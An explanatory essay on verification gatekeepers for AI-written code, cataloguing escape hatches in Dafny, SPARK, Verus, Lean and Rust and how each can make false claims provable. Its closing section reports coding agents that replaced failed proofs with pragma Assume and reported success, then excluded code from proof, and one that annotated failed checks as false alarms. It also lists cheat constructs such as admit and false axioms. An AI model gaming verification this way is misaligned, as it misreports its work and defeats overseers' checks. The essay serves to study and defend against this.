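# Can a verification gatekeeper forbid every escape hatch in real software?

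## What would a gatekeeper that forbids every escape hatch do?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should on every input, whereas testing checks only the inputs that are tried. These proofs have always taken a lot of specialised labour, so most software has none. Language models now write large amounts of code and can write some of the proofs too, which has revived an old proposal to let anyone or anything write a program, but have a machine block it from running unless it comes with a proof. Such a machine is a gatekeeper, a checker that admits a program only if it meets stated conditions.

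Verification languages contain escape hatches, which let an author declare a claim true without proof or tell the tool to skip checking a region of code. A gatekeeper that allows them seems to give up the assurance the proof was meant to provide. But software that reads a disk or calls a library written in another language has so far needed them, so a gatekeeper that refuses them all might refuse nearly everything people want to run.

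### One routine and its proof

A verifier tries to prove that, for all inputs, code meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what the code must do. Each routine's part of the specification is its contract, which defines what the routine requires of callers and what it ensures on return. The following routine looks up one element of an array in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

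```
method Get(a: array<int>, i: int) returns (x: int)
  requires 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures  x == a[i]
{
  x := a[i];
}
```

The verifier turns this text into proof obligations, logical formulas that it must prove before it accepts the code. One obligation inside the routine is that the index lies in range at the moment of the read, and that follows at once from the `requires` line. Each caller then gets an obligation of its own. Suppose another routine returns the last element of an array by calling `Get(a, a.Length - 1)`. Writing *n* for the length, the verifier has to prove

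0 ≤ *n* − 1 < *n*

from the single fact that *n* ≥ 0. This fails when *n* = 0, so the verifier rejects the caller, and rightly: the author forgot about empty arrays.

An honest author can test for the empty array before the call, or write `requires a.Length > 0` in the caller's own contract, which passes the obligation to the next caller. Another option is to add the line `assume a.Length > 0`, which is an escape hatch. It introduces an assumption, a statement the verifier takes as true without proving it, and the verifier can then prove the obligation. The program's behavior doesn't change. An empty array still produces the index −1, which causes a run-time error if the compiled language checks array accesses, or a read of whatever lies in memory just before the array if it doesn't.

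The honest version also depends on other components. The verifier could have a bug, the compiler could mistranslate the lookup, and the processor or runtime could misbehave. The runtime is the support code that a compiled program needs for things like memory allocation and input/output. The trusted computing base consists of all the components that must work correctly for the proof's guarantee to hold.

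### Checking the code instead of the author

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described an operating system kernel that accepts a binary from an untrusted source if a proof of safety comes with it. The following year, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the general scheme. Necula thought cryptographic signatures, which identify a program's producer, were a weak alternative because trusted people (and the compilers they write) make errors and occasionally act maliciously. A proof is about the code itself, so the host doesn't need to know anything about the author.

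In Necula's scheme the host first publishes a safety policy. One part of it lists the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe. The other part is an interface, which fixes what holds when the host calls the foreign code and what that code must establish before it returns or calls back. A simple procedure then works backwards through the program and computes one large formula, the verification condition. For an instruction that loads the contents of address *e* into register *r*, the rule is roughly

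VC(*i*) = (*e* is a readable address) ∧ VC(*i* + 1) with *r* replaced by the contents of *e*

so every read adds one more thing to prove. A conditional branch contributes the conditions of both paths, each on the supposition that the program took that path, and a return instruction contributes the promised postcondition. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The host computes the formula again for itself and checks that the attached proof really is a proof of it. Necula shows that if the check succeeds and the host's precondition holds at the start, the program reads only from valid memory and, if it terminates, ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition.

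The producer does nearly all of the hard work. The host needs only a proof checker, and Necula reports that a naive implementation of the checker he builds on takes a couple of pages of code. Tampering is also harmless, because if someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

The proof format has no place to write an escape hatch such as `assume`, because the host fixes the rules of inference and the producer can only combine them. The producer may attach statements to points partway through the code, which loops require. The proof can use such a statement from that point on, but it must also show that the statement holds whenever execution reaches the point. Everyday verification languages do allow `assume`, partly because programmers need to work with half-finished proofs.

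Necula says the compiler's designer or another trusted person must still write the policy, because it describes how the compiler lays out data in memory. If that description is wrong, even a valid proof is worthless. His examples were small (a routine that sums a list and some network packet filters), and he thought it unlikely that proving verification conditions directly would work for programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that produce proofs as they translate code.

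*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applies the scheme to code written by language models. The model's provider, which has plenty of computing power, is the producer, and the user is the host. The user picks a safety property from a list, for example that no file path may lead outside its directory. Operations that could violate the property are available only through a fixed set of file routines, each with a precondition that encodes the property. The model must write Dafny code in which each call to these routines provably meets its precondition. When verification fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, for up to five attempts.

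Their case study tested GPT-4 on one task, building a full path inside a user's documents folder from a file name. When asked for Python with no proof, the model joined the two strings, so a name like `../../etc/passwd` leads out of the folder. When asked for Dafny under the scheme, it produced code that verified on the first attempt, using about 3,350 tokens. One task with a 2023 model is little evidence of how often this works. The generated Dafny routine also never inspects the file name. It copies the conditions it has to meet into its own `requires` lines, which is legitimate, but the caller must then meet them, and if the caller is an unverified web form, nothing ensures that they hold. Kamran and colleagues wrote the preconditions on the file routines by hand, so the guarantee is only as good as their translation of the safety property.

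### Gatekeepers between a powerful AI and the world

Some AI safety researchers want a much larger version of this. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI should discover algorithms and express them as proof-carrying code, and that powerful hardware should run nothing else. Humans would control the specification, with help from AI. The AI could write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker", because a checker can easily validate a proof whether or not the AI that produced it is trustworthy. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python.

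They also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that way. If this argument works, it also counts against unproved assumptions, because a property that depends on one can fail wherever the assumption fails.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three components: a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier. The AI's outputs reach the world only after the verifier approves them. The paper's examples include work on ordinary program code, such as replacing buggy legacy systems with verified reimplementations, and translating C into Rust with a guarantee that the new program is equivalent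 to the old one and free of specified classes of vulnerability.

Dalrymple and colleagues in some ways ask less of code than Tegmark and Omohundro do. Their guarantee may be a bound on the probability of failure instead of a full proof, and it always holds relative to the world model. In the translation example, the world model is a set of assumptions, namely constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics who think the world is too complicated to model by arguing that any approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. So they accept assumptions, provided that outsiders can see and dispute them. Neither paper contains a rule about escape hatches in program text.

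ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has used the word "gatekeeper" somewhat differently. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced work on a gatekeeper that would itself be an AI and would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in an application such as balancing an electricity grid. This gatekeeper would supervise behaviour more than check source code. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and the programme has shifted towards societal resilience. Separately, it moved £18 million from model fine-tuning to verification tools because frontier models had improved faster than expected. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions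 around them, and people will need to audit these.

### The strict position

A gatekeeper that followed the strictest reading of the works above would refuse every escape hatch. None of them explicitly argues for such a ban, but it is easy to build a case for one from their premises.

1. The author is untrusted. It may be an AI that is careless, mistaken or hostile, and the gatekeeper has no way to know which.
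2. An escape hatch makes the verifier accept a statement on the author's word.
3. An author with that power can declare whatever the proof is missing, up to and including the conclusion.
4. So no program that contains an escape hatch may pass.

The third premise is stronger than it might look, because in the logic that verifiers use, a contradiction implies everything. A programmer who writes `assume false` at the top of a routine makes every obligation below it provable. A gatekeeper could search for that line, but it would have a harder time with `assume a.Length > 0`, which looks reasonable, holds on most runs, and hides the one case where the program goes wrong, when `a` is empty.

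Many assumptions are true and do no harm, but the gatekeeper could only tell them from the false ones by proving them, and if it could do that, the author wouldn't have needed the escape hatch. A person would have to read each assumption and vouch for it instead. This brings back some of the reliance on personal authority that Necula wanted to remove, but not all of it, since the person who vouches need not be the one who wrote the code.

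### Where a complete ban runs into trouble

Useful programs interact with things that the proof language cannot describe. Suppose the program fills the array in the example from a file by calling an operating system routine, written in C, that takes an array and returns the number of bytes it wrote. The proof of all the code that relies on this call depends on the routine's contract: the returned number is no larger than the array's length, and the routine has changed nothing else in memory. Dafny cannot analyse the C code, so somebody has to state the contract without proof.

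A run-time test can replace part of this. The program can compare the returned number with the array's length and stop if the number is too large. Necula recommended inserting such checks where they make a proof easier. But no test in the program can establish that the C routine left the rest of memory unchanged, because the routine may have overwritten the test or the data it uses before the test runs.

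How much this weakens the strict position depends on what "every escape hatch" covers. If it covers only hatches in the submitted code, the AI's program can contain no assumptions or skipped regions of its own, but it may call libraries that do, such as a file library whose contracts a human engineer wrote and reviewed. Kamran and colleagues' design is close to this, since the model can act on the world only through routines it did not write. Programs that read files can pass such a gate, but the gate's guarantee depends on whoever wrote the library.

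A ban on hatches in the whole program, including its libraries, is much stricter. The file library fails because its contract for the C routine has no proof. A sorting routine could still pass, and so could a parser that works on data already in memory. A web server would fail unless someone had proved, in a form the same verifier could use, that the operating system meets the contract for each call.

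The most ambitious version allows nothing unproved anywhere in the system, including the compiler, the operating system, the proof checker and the processor. Tegmark and Omohundro want something like this, with operating systems that are proof-carrying code and hardware that provably meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy of verified parts that goes down to the physical level, on the grounds that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Building a chain of verification from the hardware upward is still a research goal, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as future work. Even a complete chain would depend on a model of physics, and confidence in that model comes from experiment.

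## What are the escape hatches, and what does each do to a proof?

The line `assume a.Length > 0` in the array example is the most obvious kind of escape hatch. An author can also leave out a routine's body, tell the verifier to skip it, or mark an error message as a false alarm. These look nothing like assumptions, but they have much the same effect on the proof.

The examples come from Dafny, SPARK, Rust, Verus and Lean. SPARK is the part of the Ada language that AdaCore's verifier, GNATprove, can analyse. Rust is a systems language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Lean is a proof assistant for writing programs and mathematical proofs. A small program called the proof kernel makes the final check of every Lean proof.

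### The rule for assert and assume

Verifiers reduce most of a program's text to two instructions. `assert P` creates an obligation to prove *P* at that point, and `assume P` makes *P* available as a fact from that point on. Suppose that some statement *Q* must hold afterwards. Working backwards, as Necula's procedure does, the verifier has to prove

*P* ∧ *Q*, if the line is `assert P`

*P* ⇒ *Q*, if the line is `assume P`

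The first formula is equivalent to *P* ∧ (*P* ⇒ *Q*), so the verifier can use *P* to prove *Q* in both cases. With `assume`, though, nobody has had to prove *P*.

Contracts reduce to the same two instructions. A precondition is an assert at every call and an assume at the start of the routine's body. A postcondition is an assert at the end of the body and an assume after every call. In a program with no escape hatches, each of these assumes has a proved assert to back it. Most escape hatches remove the assert, or its proof, and leave the assume in place.

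Here is a routine that should return something smaller than its input.

```
method Half(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r < n
{
  r := n / 2;
}
```

The goal at the end is *r* < *n*. The assignment gives *r* the value *n*/2, so the goal before the assignment is *n*/2 < *n*, and the verifier must prove this for every integer. It is false for zero, and false for negative numbers too (half of −4 is −2, which is larger than −4). Dafny therefore rejects the routine. Now put one more line before the assignment:

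- With `assert n > 0`, the formula is *n* > 0 ∧ *n*/2 < *n*. It fails at *n* = 0, and Dafny still rejects the routine.
- With `assume n > 0`, the formula is *n* > 0 ⇒ *n*/2 < *n*. This is true for every integer, and Dafny accepts.
- With `assume false`, the formula is false ⇒ *n*/2 < *n*. This is also true for every integer.

An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so if the left side is never true, it holds whatever is on the right. The routine would still verify if its author changed the postcondition to `r == n + 1000000`. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* calls `assume` the "evil twin" of `assert` and shows that Verus accepts 2 + 2 = 5 on the line after `assume(false)`.

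A proof that contains an assumption can still be useful. With `assume n > 0`, the proof of `Half` covers only the runs in which *n* is positive when the program reaches that line. With `assume false`, it covers no runs. Callers can't see either assumption, because the contract still guarantees *r* < *n* without any condition on *n*. Writing `requires n > 0` instead would have made each caller prove the condition.

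A falsehood can be much harder to spot than `assume false`. Two assumptions may each be reasonable but contradict each other, or an assumption may contradict something the code established earlier. In Dafny, the statement `y :| assume y in Y` picks an element of the set *Y*. The word `assume` removes the usual requirement to prove that such an element exists. If *Y* is empty, the statement has the same effect as `assume false`.

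### Four families

The table sorts the hatches by what they do to the obligations and the facts.

| Family | Effect on the logic | SPARK | Dafny | Verus | Lean | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumption | Adds a fact without proof | `pragma Assume` | `assume`; a lemma with `{:axiom}` | `assume`, `admit`, `axiom fn` | `sorry`, `axiom` | `assert_unchecked` |
| Unproved region | Drops obligations inside a body; callers still use the contract | `SPARK_Mode => Off`, `Skip_Proof` | `{:verify false}`; a routine with `{:axiom}` | `external_body` | `implemented_by` | `unsafe` (drops some language guarantees; there is no contract) |
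| Suppressed message | Treats a failed obligation as settled | `pragma Annotate` with `False_Positive` or `Intentional` | none | none | none | none |
| Foreign declaration | Gives a contract to code in another language | `Import` | `{:extern}` | `external_fn_specification` | `extern` | `extern` |

The boundaries between these categories are not always sharp. A Dafny routine with no body could count as an unproved region or a foreign declaration, depending on whether anyone has written the missing code elsewhere.

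### Stated assumptions

The best argument for stated assumptions is that some facts a program depends on lie outside the program. GCC's *Pragma Assume*, in the documentation for the GNAT Ada compiler, has a good example:

```
pragma Assume (Long_Long_Integer'Size >= 64);
```

The program needs its largest integer type to have at least 64 bits. Whether it does depends on the compiler and the machine, so this cannot be proved from the source code alone. The line stating this requirement records the dependence where readers will find it. Without that line, the program would still depend on the same fact, but the dependence would be undocumented.

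Programmers also use assumptions temporarily while developing a proof. If a proof fails, they can assume an intermediate fact, see whether the rest goes through, and later replace `assume` with `assert`. Dafny warns about every `assume` so that nobody forgets this last step. Writing `assume {:axiom}` instead turns off the warning, and the author thereby accepts responsibility for the statement being true. The mark does not change the logic. Verus' developers say that a complete proof should contain no `assume`.

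An axiom is an assumption that applies more widely. In Dafny, a lemma is a routine used only for proofs, whose contract states the theorem and whose body proves it. If a programmer omits the body and adds `{:axiom}`, any code that calls the lemma can use the unproved theorem. Lean's `axiom` declares a statement true, and any later proof can use it. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a proof of whatever statement is needed at that point, and it triggers a warning. Axioms are useful for mathematics that the tool lacks, such as the property of the sine function in AdaCore's trial of coding agents. Lean's foundations include a few axioms, so a ban on all axioms would be too strict even for pure mathematics.

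Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Verus proofs, and their paper, *TLA-Verus*, describes several ways an agent could cheat. `admit()` closes the current goal without proof. `axiom fn any_fact() ensures false` declares a lemma that asserts a falsehood, and an agent that calls it can prove anything. Verus reports zero errors in both cases, as it would for a valid proof. The researchers accept that these constructs can properly be used to state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. Such facts belong at the edge of the verified code, so they don't justify assuming a lemma in the middle of a proof.

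### Unproved regions

Readers can at least see the formula in a stated assumption, but they may not see what is being assumed when a region of code is left unproved, because the assumption is that the whole body of code meets its contract.

In SPARK, `SPARK_Mode => Off` on a routine's body stops GNATprove from analysing the body, but callers can still rely on the routine's contract. In an example from AdaCore's *Identifying SPARK Code*, the contract of a procedure `Sub_Action` states that it sets its output `X` to true, and its body is excluded from analysis. An analysed procedure calls `Sub_Action` and then asserts that `X` is true, which GNATprove proves from the contract alone. The body does set `X` to true, but GNATprove would still prove the assertion if someone changed the body to set `X` to false.

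Whoever writes such a body must satisfy more than the written contract. For example, SPARK requires that functions have no side effects. The tool enforces this for code it analyses, but AdaCore makes the user responsible for the rest. AdaCore warns that a mistake here "can invalidate any or all analysis" of the SPARK part of the program. An auditor who checks the body only against the postcondition could miss such a mistake.

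Some marks skip fewer checks than others. According to AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations*, `Skip_Proof` means GNATprove issues no messages about run-time errors or functional contracts for a routine or anything nested inside it, but still checks data flow, including whether variables have values before the program reads them. `Skip_Flow_And_Proof` drops those checks as well. In Dafny, `{:axiom}` on a routine with a body removes only the check that the body meets the postcondition. Dafny still checks that the contract and the body make sense by themselves, for example that they never divide by zero. `{:verify false}` removes these checks too, and Dafny's developers discourage using it.

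A mark on one routine can also remove the proofs of others. Dafny's `{:only}` switches off verification for every other routine in the file so that a programmer can concentrate on one. It always produces a warning. Someone who read only the unverified routines would find nothing unusual, because the mark is on a different routine.

The Verus attributes `external_body` and `external` affect proofs differently. `external_body` works like SPARK's unanalysed body, in that Verus trusts the contract and ignores the code. According to Verus' *Attributes*, `external` makes Verus ignore the item completely and report an error if verified code refers to it. Because verified code can't call an `external` function directly, the function can't add a false assumption to a proof by itself. But the author can wrap it in a function marked `external_body`, which Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*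 describes as a common use of the two attributes. The proof then relies on the wrapper's contract, which is an assumption about the function inside.

In Lean, the `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiled program use a different definition from the one used in proofs. Theorems remain true of the definition used in proofs, but they are guaranteed to hold for the compiled program only if the two definitions agree, which Lean does not check.

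Dafny's `decreases *` on a loop and Verus's `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` for executable code remove the requirement to prove termination. Neither makes a false statement provable, but the proof then shows only that the answer is right if the program finishes, not that it does finish. That is enough for a server that should run forever, but it leaves half of the requirement unproved for a routine that must return before an aircraft's next control cycle. Skipping the check would be unsound for mathematical functions inside a specification. If a verifier accepted a definition such as *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + 1, which has no solution, 0 = 1 would follow.

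Unproved regions let a team verify part of a program now and rely on testing for the rest. Input and output code usually goes in these regions too. The Verus guide puts `external_body` on a function that prints a number to the screen. The developers' reason is that verifying all software is still infeasible, so some code has to stay unverified.

### Foreign declarations and how a false contract spreads

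A program that calls code in another language, such as the C routine that fills an array from a file, contains only a declaration of that code, with a name, the types of the inputs and outputs, and perhaps a contract. Ada programmers mark the declaration with `Import`, and Dafny programmers use `{:extern}`.

Dafny's verifier accepts a routine with no body, because there is nothing to check against the contract. The compiler reports an error because it has no body to compile, unless the routine is marked `{:extern}`, which indicates that the code will come from elsewhere. `{:extern}` can also be used to change a routine's name in the compiled program, so its presence alone doesn't show that a proof is missing.

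Dafny's manual uses a foreign random-number generator as an example. Given a natural number *n*, it should return a smaller natural number. The routine below it, `Pick`, uses the generator to choose an element of an array.

```
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r < n

method Pick(a: array<int>) returns (x: int)
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == x
{
  var r := Random(a.Length);
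  x := a[r];
}
```

`Pick` contains no escape hatch. The verifier accepts the read `a[r]` only if 0 ≤ *r* < *length*, which follows from the type and contract of `Random`. Taking *i* = *r* then proves the postcondition.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, the foreign code may have a bug and sometimes return *n* itself. `Pick` will then read past the end of the array, despite the proof that it can't. The error message or corrupted data will appear in `Pick` or in something that calls it, but the cause will be in a C file that the verifier never checked.

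The second problem is in the contract. No natural number is smaller than zero, so when *n* = 0 no implementation could satisfy it. If `Pick` receives an empty array, the verifier learns that 0 ≤ *r* and *r* < 0 after the call to `Random`. This is a contradiction, and the rest of `Pick` verifies for the same reason that everything verifies after `assume false`. As a result, `Pick` now has a verified contract which promises to find an element in an empty array. A caller that passes an empty array receives this impossible promise as a fact:

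```
  var a := new int[0];
  var x := Pick(a);
  assert 2 + 2 == 5;
```

The assertion follows, but it depends on a false contract on the foreign declaration two levels down. The routine in between looks fully proved, and nobody wrote an assumption where the assertion appears. This can happen because verifiers work on one routine at a time. After a call, Dafny assumes the called routine's postcondition for the rest of the caller's body, without checking how it was established. This modularity makes it feasible to verify large programs, but it also allows one false contract to affect every routine that depends on it, however many calls away.

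Dafny's developers list other common mistakes in these contracts. One is omitting the clause that specifies which memory the foreign code may modify, in which case the verifier concludes that the call changed nothing. Another is forgetting that functions in Dafny must be deterministic. If someone declares a foreign *function* `Now()` that reads the clock, the verifier assumes that `Now() == Now()`. It therefore treats the branch `if Now() != Now()` as unreachable and accepts any claim inside it, even though the program may well enter that branch. A reviewer looking for a false formula would miss this mistake because nobody wrote one.

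GNATprove generally translates a SPARK function's contract into an axiom about all possible arguments. If GNATprove doesn't analyze the function's body, a wrong postcondition becomes a false axiom about all those arguments, not just the ones in a single call.

### Suppressed messages

Automatic provers often fail on true statements, especially in arithmetic that multiplies variables together. SPARK has a construct for this case. GNATprove reports each obligation it can't prove as a check message, and the author may answer it in the code:

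```
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "divide by zero",
                 "Count includes the current user, so it is at least 1");
```

The last two strings identify the message and give a reason. A programmer uses `False_Positive` to claim that the check can never fail, or `Intentional` to concede that it can fail but claim that the failure is acceptable. MISRA, a set of coding rules for C, permits similar recorded deviations.

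Dismissing an error has nearly the same logical effect as `assume`. After a verifier tries to prove a condition, it uses that condition to check the code that follows, even if the attempt failed. In Dafny, if a program contains the same false assertion twice in a row, only the first produces an error. This is normally harmless, because the first error still prevents the program from verifying. But if the author dismisses that error, it no longer blocks verification, and the verifier still relies on the false condition. An author could write `pragma Assert (False)`, mark the resulting message as a false positive, and then prove anything about the code that follows.

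When an author uses it honestly, the annotation is narrower than `assume`. It applies to one existing proof obligation at one place in the code, and it includes a reason that someone can check.

`Intentional` is the more awkward of the two because the programmer admits that a fact used by later proofs is sometimes false. For example, a programmer may accept that an addition can overflow and let an exception handler deal with it. GNATprove verifies the next lines assuming that no overflow happened. This is fine if the compiled program checks for overflow, because the exception prevents those lines from running. If someone later compiles the program with the checks turned off for speed, it will continue with a wrong number into code whose proof no longer applies.

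### What Rust's unsafe switches off

The ordinary Rust compiler doesn't prove functional contracts, so `unsafe` has no functional proof to switch off. For example, a safe Rust program can sort a list into the wrong order and still compile.

The compiler guarantees that safe code will not use memory after freeing it, let two threads race on the same data, or cause other undefined behaviour (errors after which the language places no limits on what the program may do), provided the unsafe code beneath it is sound. Inside an `unsafe` block, the programmer may do a few things that the compiler can't check, such as following a raw pointer, calling a function marked `unsafe`, using a global variable that other code can change, or reading a field of a union (a piece of memory with several possible types). The compiler's other checks still apply inside the block, including the borrowing rules for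 ordinary references. Programmers need these unchecked operations to control devices, call C libraries and build certain data structures.

A programmer who writes `unsafe` promises that these operations are valid. If the promise is false, the damage may appear in safe code far from the block. A false promise can also undermine a Verus proof, because Verus relies on the Rust compiler for part of its reasoning. The Verus guide gives the example of `unsafe impl Send for X`, which declares that values of type `X` may safely move between threads. Even if the programmer tells Verus to ignore this line, the Rust compiler acts on it and accepts programs it would otherwise reject. A false declaration could therefore let a data race into a program whose functional proof depends on there being none.

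Rust also has a counterpart of `assume`, the library function `assert_unchecked`, which tells the compiler that a condition holds so that it can produce faster code. If the condition is false, the program has undefined behaviour, whereas a false `assume` in Dafny doesn't change the compiled program.

### Turning an assumption into a run-time check

Some assumptions can be tested while the program runs. With Dafny's `expect P`, the verifier assumes *P*, and the compiler inserts a test that halts the program if *P* is false. Every run that continues past that line satisfies *P* there, so the proof of the later code covers it. `expect false` would not help an author cheat, because the program would halt when it reached that line.

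Dafny's developers suggest wrapping a foreign routine in this way. Their first version of the wrapper has two faults, which they point out themselves. It declares the result as a natural number and never tests that it isn't negative, and it permits *n* = 0. A version with both repairs looks like this:

```
method {:extern} RawRandom(n: int) returns (r: int)

method Random(n: int) returns (r: int)
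  requires n > 0
  ensures 0 <= r < n
{
  r := RawRandom(n);
  expect 0 <= r < n;
}
```

The foreign declaration no longer guarantees anything about the size of its result, and the wrapper's guarantee holds for every call that returns, provided the foreign code doesn't interfere with the rest of the program. Dafny must now prove that `Pick`'s array isn't empty before the call to `Random`. It can't, so it rejects `Pick` and the author learns about the mistake.

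If `expect P` comes before `assert P`, the assertion succeeds trivially because the verifier already assumes *P*. Putting `assert P` first makes the pair a test of the compiler, because if `expect P` then fails at run time, the compiled program doesn't match the proof.

In Ada, the GNAT compiler treats `pragma Assume` exactly like `pragma Assert`, and the `Assertion_Policy` setting determines whether the executable includes the test. Testing the integer-size assumption adds almost no overhead, but a reader can't tell from the pragma whether a given executable tests it. In Verus, `assume` is never tested at run time because it is ghost code, which exists only for the verifier and is erased by the compiler. The programmer can instead write an ordinary `if` that returns an error when the condition is false. Verus can then rely on the condition in the other branch, so the program needs no escape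 hatch for it.

A test changes how a program fails as well as how likely it is to fail. Stopping is usually better than continuing with corrupted data, but in a pacemaker or a flight controller it may be just as bad. Someone has to decide what the program does when the test fails, and the proof of the normal case doesn't help with that decision.

Many assumptions have no adequate test. `expect` accepts only expressions that the compiled program can evaluate, which excludes anything that mentions ghost variables. An axiom about all integers would need infinitely many tests, and a run can check only the values that occur in it. Two matching results from a function don't establish that it is deterministic. A timer can detect that a routine has run for too long, but not that it would never have finished. Rust code can test whether a raw pointer is null, but has no general way to test whether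 it still points to live memory of the right type. For `SPARK_Mode => Off` and `external_body`, whether an adequate test exists depends on what the contract guarantees, as it did for the C routine that fills an array from a file.

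## What do AI coding agents do when a proof will not go through?

The strict position assumes that the author is unreliable. Several teams have tested, in the role of author, coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run tools and read the output over many steps with little supervision. When they could not complete a proof, some agents used an escape hatch and reported that they had finished.

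### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote in Ada and SPARK at secunet, a German security company. It includes cryptographic routines, the TLS, IKEv2 and SSH protocols for setting up encrypted connections, and a messaging client that runs without an ordinary operating system. Philipp started with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality.

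Philipp's agents wrote the code, contracts, tests and annotations, which is a much bigger job than models were doing shortly before. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could add missing proof annotations to existing SPARK programs, and it succeeded in 50.7% of cases.

The agent gets a description of the task or a published standard. It writes tests and contracts, then the code, and runs GNATprove. If a check fails, GNATprove returns an error message, often with a counterexample. The agent decides whether the cause is a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant (a statement that must hold on every pass through a loop) or a limit of the prover. It tries simple repairs first, such as narrower number types, and only then gives the provers more time. Philipp set the direction and reviewed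 the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations in about 78,000 lines of code, 44,241 of them in the agents' code and 5,039 in a hash map that a human wrote. For the hash functions, AES encryption and the X25519 key exchange, the proofs show that the code computes the specified function. For the network protocols and the schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they show only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflow. FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. This is only one comparison, but it explains why people want to use these agents despite their faults.

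In the first attempt at ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it inserted `pragma Assume` in place of the proofs and reported success. Philipp found this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instruction file. The agent stopped adding these assumptions but began excluding code from proof with `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places, which is harder to review.

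Philipp decided not to ban the second construct outright because the network socket code needs it. He relies on the instruction file and human review instead of an automatic check.

Two obligations in the collection were beyond the automatic provers: a fact about byte positions in ML-KEM and an identity about transposing an 8 × 8 grid of bits in AES. Philipp gave the agent access to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and the agent wrote both proofs there. The finished collection contains no assumed mathematical axioms. So a difficult obligation doesn't always need an escape hatch if the agent can use a stronger prover.

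Even with every obligation proved, the collection had defects. The SSH standard derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

Standard: HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ session identifier)

Agent: HASH(*K* ‖ *X* ‖ *H* ‖ session identifier)

No contract specified the order, so GNATprove could not detect the mistake. The opening handshake also appeared to work, because it depends only on *H*. The mistake showed up when the agent's code exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both might have contained the same mistake and exchanged packets without error.

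In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoding routine that was correct only for the smallest of the standard's parameter sets. Published test values for the larger sets revealed the error. A routine can also compute the right answer and still leak a secret key through how long it takes to run. SPARK's functional proofs don't cover timing, so Philipp added two timing-analysis tools to the loop as a pass/fail test. A ban on escape hatches would have caught none of these problems, because they come from what the specification leaves out.

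### A drone service with real bugs in it

AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes a smaller trial. OpenUxAS is software from the US Air Force Research Laboratory for coordinating several drones. Aiello, a product manager at AdaCore, asked an agent to translate one OpenUxAS service from C++ into SPARK. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. The post doesn't name the model or count the escape hatches.

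The agent translated the C++ service into about a thousand lines that compiled, and it fixed several bugs by comparing the new service's output with the original's. Aiello then asked it to prove the absence of run-time errors. It proved very little and, in his words, "littered my code" with `pragma Annotate` justifications of failed checks.

Aiello spent the next couple of weeks, on and off, working with the agent to find out why the checks had failed. Some of the code was merely hard to prove. The agent had nested it more than ten levels deep, which gave the provers too much context. It had also copied the general-purpose number types from C++, so nothing limited the size of the inputs and GNATprove couldn't rule out overflow. Floating-point arithmetic needed many intermediate assertions.

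Other checks failed because the code was wrong. The C++ service mishandled the case of a sensor that isn't pointed at the ground, and calculated a nearly infinite or even negative width for the strip of ground the sensor could see. The agent had copied this bug. The comparison tests couldn't catch it because they treated the C++ output as correct. An annotation calling one of these failed checks a false alarm would have been wrong and would have hidden the first good evidence of the bug.

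The sine function caused a different kind of problem. SPARK's contract for sine guarantees only a result between −1 and 1, and part of the service needed a tighter bound. An example of the kind of fact required is

if 0 ≤ *x* ≤ π/6, then 0 ≤ sin *x* ≤ 1/2

AdaCore added the bound as an axiom. A comment justifies it by evaluating sine at the two ends of the range and asserting that it's monotonic in between. Aiello thought a formal proof in a separate theorem prover would be overkill. The argument is reasonable, though nobody has proved it for the floating-point routine the program calls. A gate that refused all axioms would reject the service until somebody supplied that proof. The agent later proposed a similar axiom, and Aiello judged it correct.

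He then wrote what he had learned into an instruction file, and with the first draft of this file the agent completed the proof automatically. The lessons came from the same service, so this is weak evidence of how the agent would do on unfamiliar code. But it suggests that the agent had filled the code with justifications partly because it didn't know how to write SPARK that can be proved.

### A model trained against a verifier

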